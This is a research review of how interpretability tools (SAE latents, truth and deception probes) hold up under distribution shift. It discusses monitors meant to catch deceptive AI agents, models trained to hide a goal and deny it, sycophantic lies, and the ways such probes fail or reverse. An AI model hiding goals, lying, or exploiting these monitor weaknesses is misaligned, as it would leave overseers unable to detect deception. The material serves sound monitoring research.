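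The researchers chose these latents as examples because their interpretations were clear. They measured specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the latent is active. A latent could score perfectly on this and still miss most pictures of the bridge, so the result shows that transfer to images is possible, but not how reliable or common it is.

Studies of other models give mixed results. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) examined LLaVA, a language model that also takes images as input. For most of the object classes tested, the latents most active on the object's name overlapped with those most active on pictures of it, though the paper calls this analysis preliminary. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) studied models that turn images and captions into vectors in a shared space,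 and found that most latents responded only to images or only to text. Images and text occupied separate regions of the space, connected by pairs of latents, one for images and one for text, that responded to related content. The text latent in such a pair would fail to detect its concept in images, even though the model connects the two.

The direction of transfer may matter too. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that SAEs trained on captions transferred to images better than SAEs trained on images transferred to captions. Both kinds still worked best on the type of data they were trained on.

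### Why a general latent misses particular cases

A latent can miss part of its concept even if the discovery data contained many examples of that part. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a latent in Gemma 2 2B that is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word is active instead. They call this feature absorption and show that the sparsity penalty causes it when one concept never occurs without another.

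Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for whatever is specific to "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles. Ignoring everything else the model represents, the activation is p on "sun" and p + q on "short". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | p | p |
| Direction of latent 2 | q | (p + q)/√2 |
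| Values on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Values on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Sum of values on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Absorption therefore lowers the loss by 0.59λ every time "short" occurs, without raising it on other words. It would also lower a penalty on the number of active latents. The encoder only has to keep latent 1 inactive on "short", and it can do this by taking the dot product of the activation with p − q, which is 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Latent 1 then means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

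Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent did not activate if the second feature was present.

The researchers checked that Gemma still used the missing information. The latent for "short" was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, and this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction. The model therefore treated "short" like any other word starting with S, and the fault was in the dictionary.

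A small gap in what a latent detects can become serious when the inputs change. If "short" makes up 1% of the S-words in the discovery data, a latent that misses only that word has 99% recall. In clothing reviews where "short" makes up 30% of S-words, the latent's recall drops to 70%, and reconstruction error does not reveal the drop.

Other shifts separate concepts that always occurred together. Suppose every refund request in the discovery data was a complaint, so the refund latent absorbed the complaint direction. In the shifted data, some customers politely ask how refunds work. If p is now the complaint direction and q the refund direction, the activation for these texts is q. The refund latent still has a value of 1.41 and adds p + q to the reconstruction, as if the customer had complained, so here the reconstruction error does increase.

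If a linear probe finds positive examples that the latent misses, absorption is a likely explanation. A researcher can test for it by ablating the other latents that are active on those examples. Chanin and colleagues counted a case only when the main latents did not activate at all, the probe was right, and a single other latent aligned with the probe had a much larger effect than the rest. This probably undercounts absorption, because it excludes cases where the main latents activate too weakly. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries, so moving to a larger SAE may make the problem worse.

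A broader test for missed cases needs no labels. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and asked for ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate it. Among the latents they examined in a million-latent SAE, 1,347 had very good interpretability scores. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

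Poor imitation does not seem to explain why some generated texts fail to activate a latent. In blind comparisons, people judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Tian and colleagues also found that wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity. Because the generated texts closely resemble the discovery data, a latent that fails this test is a poor candidate for use under any larger shift, and one that passes still has to be tested on the shifted data.

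### The same request in a different presentation

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* found that changing only the presentation of a request shifts the activity of certain latents. For six kinds of change, it also measured the overlap between the full sets of active latents in two versions, which is the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. It always measured this at the end of a phrase that every version shared.

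| Change to a sentence about Maya buying concert tickets | Average overlap for this type of change |
|---|---|
| Put an unrelated sentence about an office window in front | 0.38 |
| Put a distracting note about bicycles in front | 0.36 |
| Ask the model to restate and answer the request | 0.39 |
| Put the label "Prompt:" in front | 0.38 |
| Add a comma | 0.69 |
| Replace "Maya" with "Olivia" | 0.78 |

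If each version has 60 active latents, an overlap of 0.38 means they share only about 33. Replacing a word in the sentence changed fewer latents than adding text before it.

Some of this change is legitimate, since a latent that represents the office window should be active after someone mentions it. In Pythia-70M, preventing the model from attending to the added text reduced the response to under a tenth of its original size. Added content is a weaker explanation for the change caused by a label such as "Prompt:", which adds almost none.

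The researchers also trained a classifier on the latents of two models to detect harmful prompts, and then froze it. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 under all six changes, but 4.2% to 9.5% of its decisions flipped. Resetting about 20 latents to their values on the original prompt reversed roughly 72% of the errors. Harmful and harmless prompts remained mostly separable, but a small group of latents moved many borderline cases across the threshold.

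Heindrich and colleagues reworded the instructions around SQuAD questions in five ways and saw little effect on the accuracy of a few latents chosen for one concept. The overlap, by contrast, counts every active latent. Many of the active latents can therefore change while detection of a particular concept stays stable, and the only way to find out whether a latent still detects its concept is to test that latent.

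### Harmful intent and the dispute about what it shows

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected latents to do better than probes on shifted data, because a detector with only a few latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They tested this in Gemma 2 9B on requests with harmful intent.

The shifted data came from different collections of requests and included jailbreaks absent from the training data. It also included harmless tasks that quoted harmful text, such as repeating a harmful request in capital letters. A detector that reacted to alarming words would wrongly flag these tasks as harmful.

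An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Combinations of around 20 latents were nearly perfect on new examples of the original kind but clearly worse on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the probe.

The SAE also lost information that mattered mainly under the shift. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had a lower AUROC than one trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on ordinary test data and 0.048 on shifted data.

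The comparison was somewhat unfair to the latents. The team had read the most predictive ones and noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training, which presumably also helped the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, so using only a few latents would not protect against them. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and other negative findings.

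Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that the experiment tests a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. He said this might not be true even with a perfect SAE. He thought it would be fairer to let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that members of his or her team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserves, but maintained that such a large gap counts against SAEs because it means they failed to find the right concepts.

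The objection is convincing for the detectors with few latents, but it doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstructions. That probe could use every direction and still lost accuracy on the shifted data, so this loss comes from the SAE. The single latents provide little evidence about transfer because they didn't detect harmful intent on the training data either.

A reader in the same discussion raised the further possibility that the model has its own concept, which only roughly matches what people label as harmful intent. A latent could track that concept accurately on all inputs and still score poorly against human labels. The reader suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses a request. If a latent predicts refusals on shifted data better than it predicts the human labels, the description "harmful intent" is inaccurate, and the latent may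 have kept its meaning.

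## Does a probe still separate the same classes?

In the harmful-intent experiment, an ordinary linear probe transferred almost perfectly. Other probes have ranked nearly every example the wrong way round once the examples included the word "not". If two properties always occur together in the training examples, a probe's direction may mix them. Researchers have studied this most closely with truth probes, which they train on activations from true and false statements and test on other kinds of statements.

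### A probe that reverses on negated statements

Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let p be +1 for an affirmative statement ("Paris is in France") and −1 for a negated one ("Paris is not in France"). Suppose a model's activation is

h = t u + t p v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. The direction u carries truth. The direction v carries the product tp, which is +1 for a true affirmative statement and also for a false negated one. Both of these name a city and the country it really belongs to, so v amounts to whether the two names go together.

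A probe with direction u + 2v gives the score t + 2tp:

| Statement | Activation | Score along u + 2v | Score along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | u + v | 3 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −u − v | −3 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | u − v | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −u + v | 1 | −1 |

The probe's score is 3t on affirmative statements and −t on negated ones, so its AUROC is 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones. Affirmative examples alone could not have revealed the problem, because their activations all equal t(u + v), and any direction au + bv with a + b above zero separates the two classes perfectly. On negated statements, such a direction gives a score of t(a − b), which is correct only if a is larger than b.

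Training on both affirmative and negated statements recovers u. One standard method subtracts the average activation of the false examples from the average activation of the true ones. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the true average is ½(u + v) + ½(u − v) = u and the false average is −u, so v cancels and the difference is 2u.

If the training examples are all affirmative, the mixture depends on how strongly the model represents each property. The activation can be written as αtu + βtpv, where α and β are the two strengths. The difference in averages then points along αu + βv, and its score on a negated statement is t(α² − β²). The probe therefore ranks negated statements correctly if α is larger, ranks them in reverse if β is larger, and can't separate them if the two are equal. If β is twice α, the direction is u + 2v, and the difference in averages ranks negated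 statements correctly only if more than 37.5% of the training statements are negated. Logistic regression, which fits a direction that separates all the examples, would need far fewer negated statements in this noise-free model.

### The layer decides which property dominates

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, saw this pattern in Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were perpendicular in somewhat later layers and aligned in still later ones. The formula above gives the same sequence. Its two directions, αu + βv and αu − βv, are nearly opposite when β is much larger than α, perpendicular when they are equal, and nearly identical when α is much larger.

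Marks and Tegmark offered a similar explanation, in which a feature such as "close association" correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. As expected if this is right, probes trained on statements together with their opposites transferred better to other datasets. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

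They also checked whether the probes were just detecting probable text. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true statements about cities tended to be probable (a correlation of 0.85), but true negated statements tended to be improbable (−0.63), since "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so text probability cannot explain the truth probes' success.

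In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along a polarity-dependent direction, like v, and a general one, like u:

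| Layer | Share along v | Share along u |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16 the general direction explained more. The label "truth" was therefore wrong for the early-layer probes from the start. Someone who chose the earliest layer with a perfect score on held-out affirmative statements would have chosen a reversed probe.

The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the 70-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Marks and Tegmark's results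 are consistent with this, since the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model and aligned in the largest one.

But Bao and colleagues tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so one would expect mixed results. A probe on a later layer might have transferred on more topics. Bao and colleagues also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold.

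Their experiments include a control to test whether a probe creates the structure it seems to find. For statements about animals, the four types of probe had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and 1.0 on the trained model.

### From simple facts to questions, counting and sums

Once the training data included negated statements, Bao and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.1-8B transferred well to several other forms of input. Probes trained on single statements worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder on three topics. They also worked on trivia questions and on exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice collection. Including wrong answers to earlier questions in the prompt made almost no difference, so the probes seemed to classify the final answer, with the rest serving as context.

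In a practical trial, 55% of the model's sampled trivia answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the sampled answers, and 64% of the accepted answers were correct. It therefore transferred well enough to help, but it accepted many wrong answers.

Surprisingly, probes refitted on exam questions generally had a lower AUROC on new exam questions than the probes trained on simple statements. One possible reason is that the model never learned many of the exam answers, in which case the labels would not match anything in its activations. A refitted probe's AUROC is therefore not always an upper limit on what a probe could achieve.

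Probes transferred poorly when the statements required counting or several steps of arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities was nearly perfect on such lists but had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A new probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the old probe missed. New probes also did worse on lists of three cities than on lists of two. With two cities, the model can check each one without counting, so longer lists may require a different computation.

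For arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three. These failures are hard to interpret because the study did not measure whether the model could answer the questions itself. Harder statements were also longer, so length may account for part of the drop.

Even adding an instruction to the prompt can change a probe's direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, a probe trained on these activations was almost at right angles to one trained on the bare statements, and in some layers the bare-statement probe did much worse on prompts with the instruction. A prefix of meaningless words also changed the direction, though less. The instruction did improve transfer between tasks. For probes trained on single-operation sums, the average AUROC on simple facts rose from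 0.96 to 1.0. A probe should therefore be trained with the same prompt it will be used with.

### Training on more varied data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on new questions from the same set but 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. When they trained on 41 datasets instead, accuracy on the same eight rose to about 70%, although none of the 41 came from the same types of task as those eight.

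The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, as ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found something similar with at most ten examples of spam. Adding many ordinary emails to the training data raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on new emails, but by only 0.012 on text messages. With 50 to 150 examples of spam, the extra emails slightly lowered the AUROC on text messages.

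Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model can have a general representation of truth even when a probe fails to transfer. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others.

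The same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two other datasets. One contained sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the dataset counted a true statement as the lie. That label is debatable, and a probe that perfectly separated true statements from false ones would have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which again suggests that the direction is partly reversed.

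Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. So one direction does work across all their data, but training on a single domain did not find it.

A probe trained jointly on several domains can succeed on all of them even if they share no representation of truth. Suppose a statement's truth value t is represented as ta in one domain and tb in another, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. A probe trained on either domain scores 0 on the other, but a probe along a + b scores t on both. If a third domain uses a direction c, perpendicular to both a and b, the joint probe scores 0 there. Testing whether a probe's direction works on new domains therefore requires a domain left out of the training data.

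Ying and colleagues also found directions that separate true from false in one domain but are close to chance in the others. They conclude that general and domain-specific truth directions both exist. Pushing activations along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. The best direction for readout therefore need not have the expected effect when activations are pushed along it.

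Comparing directions by their angle can be misleading. For two probe directions w_A and w_B, Ying and colleagues used

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. Take w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), and let the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the probes disagree. The weighted similarity is 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83, because the axis on which they differ hardly matters for these data.

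Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain, so it cannot replace a transfer test. But the result shows that a refitted probe may still separate the same classes even when its direction is very different from the original's.

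Later training of the model can also change how well a probe transfers. Probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A probe's transfer results for one version of a model therefore may not hold for the next.

### Honest answers that set off a deception probe

A truth probe classifies statements as true or false, while a deception probe has to detect when the model is stating something it represents as false. Researchers often train deception probes on instruction pairs. They give the model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and train the probe to tell the two apart. They leave out the last few tokens of the statement so that the probe learns the effect of the instruction rather than whether the full statement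 is true.

Such a probe may still learn something broader than deception, such as playing a role or saying false things for any reason. To test this, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, wrote honest texts that resemble deceptive ones:

- Sarcasm, and a game in which the user asks for wrong answers only.
- Characters with mistaken beliefs, such as a medieval peasant or an alien.
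- Deceptive lines that the model only recites as an actor, translates or paraphrases.

Two published probes, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-playing scenarios, often flagged these texts as deceptive. The probes therefore respond to falsehood as well as deception. This doesn't show up on ordinary test sets if nearly all their false statements are also deceptive.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe an even clearer error. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to act as a Boeing spokesperson, protect the company's reputation and play down certain information. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The usual instruction-pair probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about outright lying correctly classified it as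 honest. The researchers suggest that the usual probe may respond when the model departs from its assigned role.

That would also explain the probe's AUROC of 0.374 on one dataset of lies told under pressure. A score this far below 0.5 suggests that the probe was picking up a systematic signal that was inversely related to lying. Deception probes can also reverse during a long conversation.

### One probe or several?

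Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance. The choice of facts and the choice among three layers explained only 2.5% and 2.7%. They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

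| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Usual instruction pair | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

They conclude that deception is too varied for a universal detector, and that organisations should choose probes for the kinds they worry about.

The gain of 0.108 is optimistic because the researchers chose the specialised probe for each dataset by its score on that dataset. The best of 16 candidates will score well partly by luck. To check this, they split each dataset in half, chose a probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so much of the difference between the probes is real. Choosing a probe in advance worked less reliably. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the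 usual one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only eight.

Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the information needed to separate the classes was present, though these probes may also have learned quirks of each dataset. The specialised probes closed only about a third of the gap between the usual probe and a refitted one.

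### A much larger collection of falsehoods

*Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), seems to weaken the case against a single detector. They trained probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false, without trying to determine whether it intends to deceive. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. In most of those, the transcript itself shows that the statement is false, for example because the assistant gave a wrong answer and then said it had answered accurately.

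The probes were tested on AI agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out another. A question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" followed each action. The score was the difference between the probe's output when the reply was "No" and when it was "Yes", which removes whatever the context adds equally to both outputs. The steps before an agent began its secret task counted as negatives, so a probe that only detected the secret instructions would have raised false alarms on those steps.

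Most of the training data consists of short, artificial conversations, so agent tasks are a large shift. On two collections of these tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, and the best monitors that read the text of the agents' actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976.

Several things affected the results:

- Model size. Every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family.
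- Amount of data. Performance kept improving up to the full training set.
- Type of probe. On most of the larger models, combinations of linear probes did about as well as more complex ones. On Kimi K3, however, they had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for probes that combine information across tokens and layers.
- The added question. Its wording changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 on a small model but by at most 0.06 on models in the same family with nine billion parameters or more.

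The newer probes kept improving with more data, whereas those of Liu and colleagues did about as well with ten examples from each dataset as with 800. Part of the reason may be that some of the newer probes have many more parameters to fit.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tried cases where the text alone doesn't show whether the model is lying. They used models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, plus one of their own. The same denial is a lie from a model that has the goal and honest from a model that doesn't. The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.63 on the worst. But comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying did about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the main probe, so the probes had no clear advantage over asking the model in this setting.

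One of these models favoured a fictional cloud provider when the prompt described the user as a business customer and behaved normally with other users. The probe separated true from false denials almost perfectly for business customers (AUROC 0.997). For other users, its AUROC was 0.75, and at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of true denials, it caught only 2% of false ones. The researchers suggest that with these other users the model may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe has kept its meaning and the label is wrong, but the probe still fails an auditor who wants to find the hidden goal.

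These results are better evidence about readout than about detection. Hollinsworth and colleagues reported how many harmful steps each monitor caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, but they set the threshold using the test data. They also note that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

### Testing a probe on whole distributions it has never seen

Randomly setting aside a fifth of the examples tests a probe only on the distributions it was trained on. The alternative is to hold out a whole dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) defines this leave-one-dataset-out score for datasets D₁ to D_K as

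LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 29 datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.01 under ordinary cross-validation, but 0.25 to 0.30 when whole datasets were held out. In the second case, accuracy depended more on which dataset was held out than on the kind of probe. On one held-out dataset, all five kinds were less than 3% accurate, apparently because the scores had shifted across the fixed threshold.

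A researcher with a new probe can proceed as follows.

1. Train on several distributions in which the suspected confounders differ. For truth, this means both affirmative and negated statements. For deception, it means lies and honest answers in the same roles, formats and tones. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows why. Its probes were meant to tell test prompts from real use, but they labelled over 94% of real-use prompts as tests when the prompts were formatted like a benchmark. Training on pairs that separated format from context fixed this.

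2. Hold out each distribution in turn. Keep different versions of the same question on the same side of the split, and use only the training distributions to choose the layer, the type of probe and the prompt. Otherwise the held-out data has already influenced the probe.

3. Look at every held-out score, especially the lowest. AUROCs of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 average 0.725, which looks like a mediocre probe. In fact it is a very good probe that reverses on one distribution, and the remedy is to find out what changed sign there.

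4. Test the threshold separately from the ranking. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) resets the cut-off on each held-out dataset so that the probe flags the same share of examples as were positive in training. This needs no labels, but it assumes that positives are equally common in both places. If half the training examples are lies and only one in a thousand real answers is, the method will flag half of all real answers.

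5. Test honest look-alikes, such as fiction, sarcasm, translations and innocent mistakes, and report the false-alarm rate for each kind. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 answers are lies. A probe that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If a tenth of the answers are fiction and the probe flags 30% of those, there are about 3,000 false alarms from fiction alone.

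6. If the probe fails on a distribution, add some of that data, retrain, and then hold out a distribution that has not yet played any part. Success on the data just added shows only that one direction can fit all the known cases.

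## Does a direction keep its meaning during a conversation?

A probe that works on every held-out dataset can still fail partway through a conversation. Each message becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so the input can drift far from the data used to find the probe's direction, even when the question stays the same. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this drift can reverse a truth probe's classifications on the topic under discussion.

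### Scoring both answers to a question

The researchers used a language model to write yes/no questions about basic science and about the model's identity, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The language model then rewrote each question to make the opposite answer true. This balanced the set, so a probe could not succeed by telling "yes" from "no". The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once with "Yes" as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to separate factual from non-factual answers, and kept the other 10% for testing.

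Because the researchers supply both answers, they can score a question at any point in a conversation, whatever the model itself would say. They summarise the scores as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over all questions q

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. Take two questions with made-up scores:

| Question | Point in the conversation | Factual answer | Other answer | Difference |
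|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | Start | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Do you have conscious experiences? | Start | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | End | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Do you have conscious experiences? | End | −1 | 2 | −3 |

The margin falls from 8 to 2. It stays positive even though one question has reversed, so it makes sense to calculate separate margins for on-topic and off-topic questions, as Lampinen and colleagues did. Like AUROC, the margin doesn't change when all the scores shift equally, even if the shift moves them across a monitor's threshold.

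### Opposite day

The researchers trained the first version of the probe only on questions with no earlier conversation. They then put a short script in front of the test questions. In it, the user declares that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers, and the model says, for example, that the Earth is larger than the sun. The probe separated the answers much less well after the first exchange, and had reversed by the end of the script. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

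One explanation is that this probe never measured factuality. Developers train chat models to answer factually, so in an ordinary conversation the factual answer is also the expected one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separates the two with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1) that the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those prompts could be tracking either. In versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to play the game, such a probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on prompts from rivals, a near-perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, although the second probe may have been reading a copy of it from the prompt.

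To deal with the overlap, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the probe's training data, much as researchers add negated statements when training a truth probe. They used the resulting, more robust probe in their main experiments.

### What reversed and what held

The researchers replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative.

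The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions answered correctly | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

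This makes the probe unreliable as a monitor. After the chakra conversation, the model answered every question on the topic wrongly, and the probe tended to score those wrong answers as the factual ones. The consciousness results are harder to interpret because people disagree about the right answers, which is partly why the researchers included the chakra conversation.

The general facts stayed stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues used accuracy on general questions within these same conversations as one criterion for choosing the probe's layer. However, the contrast between general and topical questions appeared in all the layers where factuality was reliably readable, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the contrast.

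Several variations help to show what causes the reversal:

- Live conversation. The researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing it slightly to fit the replies. The scores changed in much the same way as in the replay.
- Two sides of an argument. In a scripted debate between two copies of a language model, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.
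- Self-criticism. After the chakra conversation, they added an exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The topical margin moved most of the way back but did not become positive. The margin for general facts also shrank, which the researchers had not expected.
- Stories. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the scores. One about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.
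- Model size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. The smallest model may simply be worse at using context.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a direction's effect on the model's answers stays the same during a conversation. They fitted another direction to activations just before the answer, then pushed activations along it. With no earlier conversation, this made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakra conversation it made "yes" less likely. The effect on consciousness questions was the same before and after the conversation.

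### What the reversal means

Three interpretations are possible, corresponding roughly to an outdated fit, a wrong description and a changed computation:

- The direction changed its meaning. The model still distinguishes true from false answers on the topic, but along another direction.
- The direction always tracked what the model's current role would assert. In ordinary conversations that role is a factual assistant, so the direction looks like factuality.
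- The model's representation of the facts changed. It no longer represents the false claims about chakras as false.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play interpretation, and the debate is the best evidence for it. If the model's view of the facts had changed, it would have to change back every time the model switched sides. The stories also support this interpretation, because they contain striking claims that the model doesn't assert as its own. General facts stayed stable, which counts against the idea that the direction reversed its meaning for all inputs. That stability fits role-play, because a model that calls itself a god can still agree that sound does not travel through a vacuum.

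If the role-play interpretation is right, the direction must track what the role sincerely asserts rather than what it says in a game. It can't just track the next answer, because the training data forced the probe to separate facts from the reversed answers given in a game of opposite day.

There is some evidence against even this version. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, told Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements the figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with false statements he or she would have rejected. The model adopted the identity in every test, and the statements the figure would have believed scored as more true. But the shift was small, and those statements still scored close to the other false ones. The researchers placed each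 statement in the user's message, but scoring it as the model's own words gave similar results. The chakra conversation still differs in that the model's side already contained claims of the kind being tested, so adopting a role may not be enough by itself.

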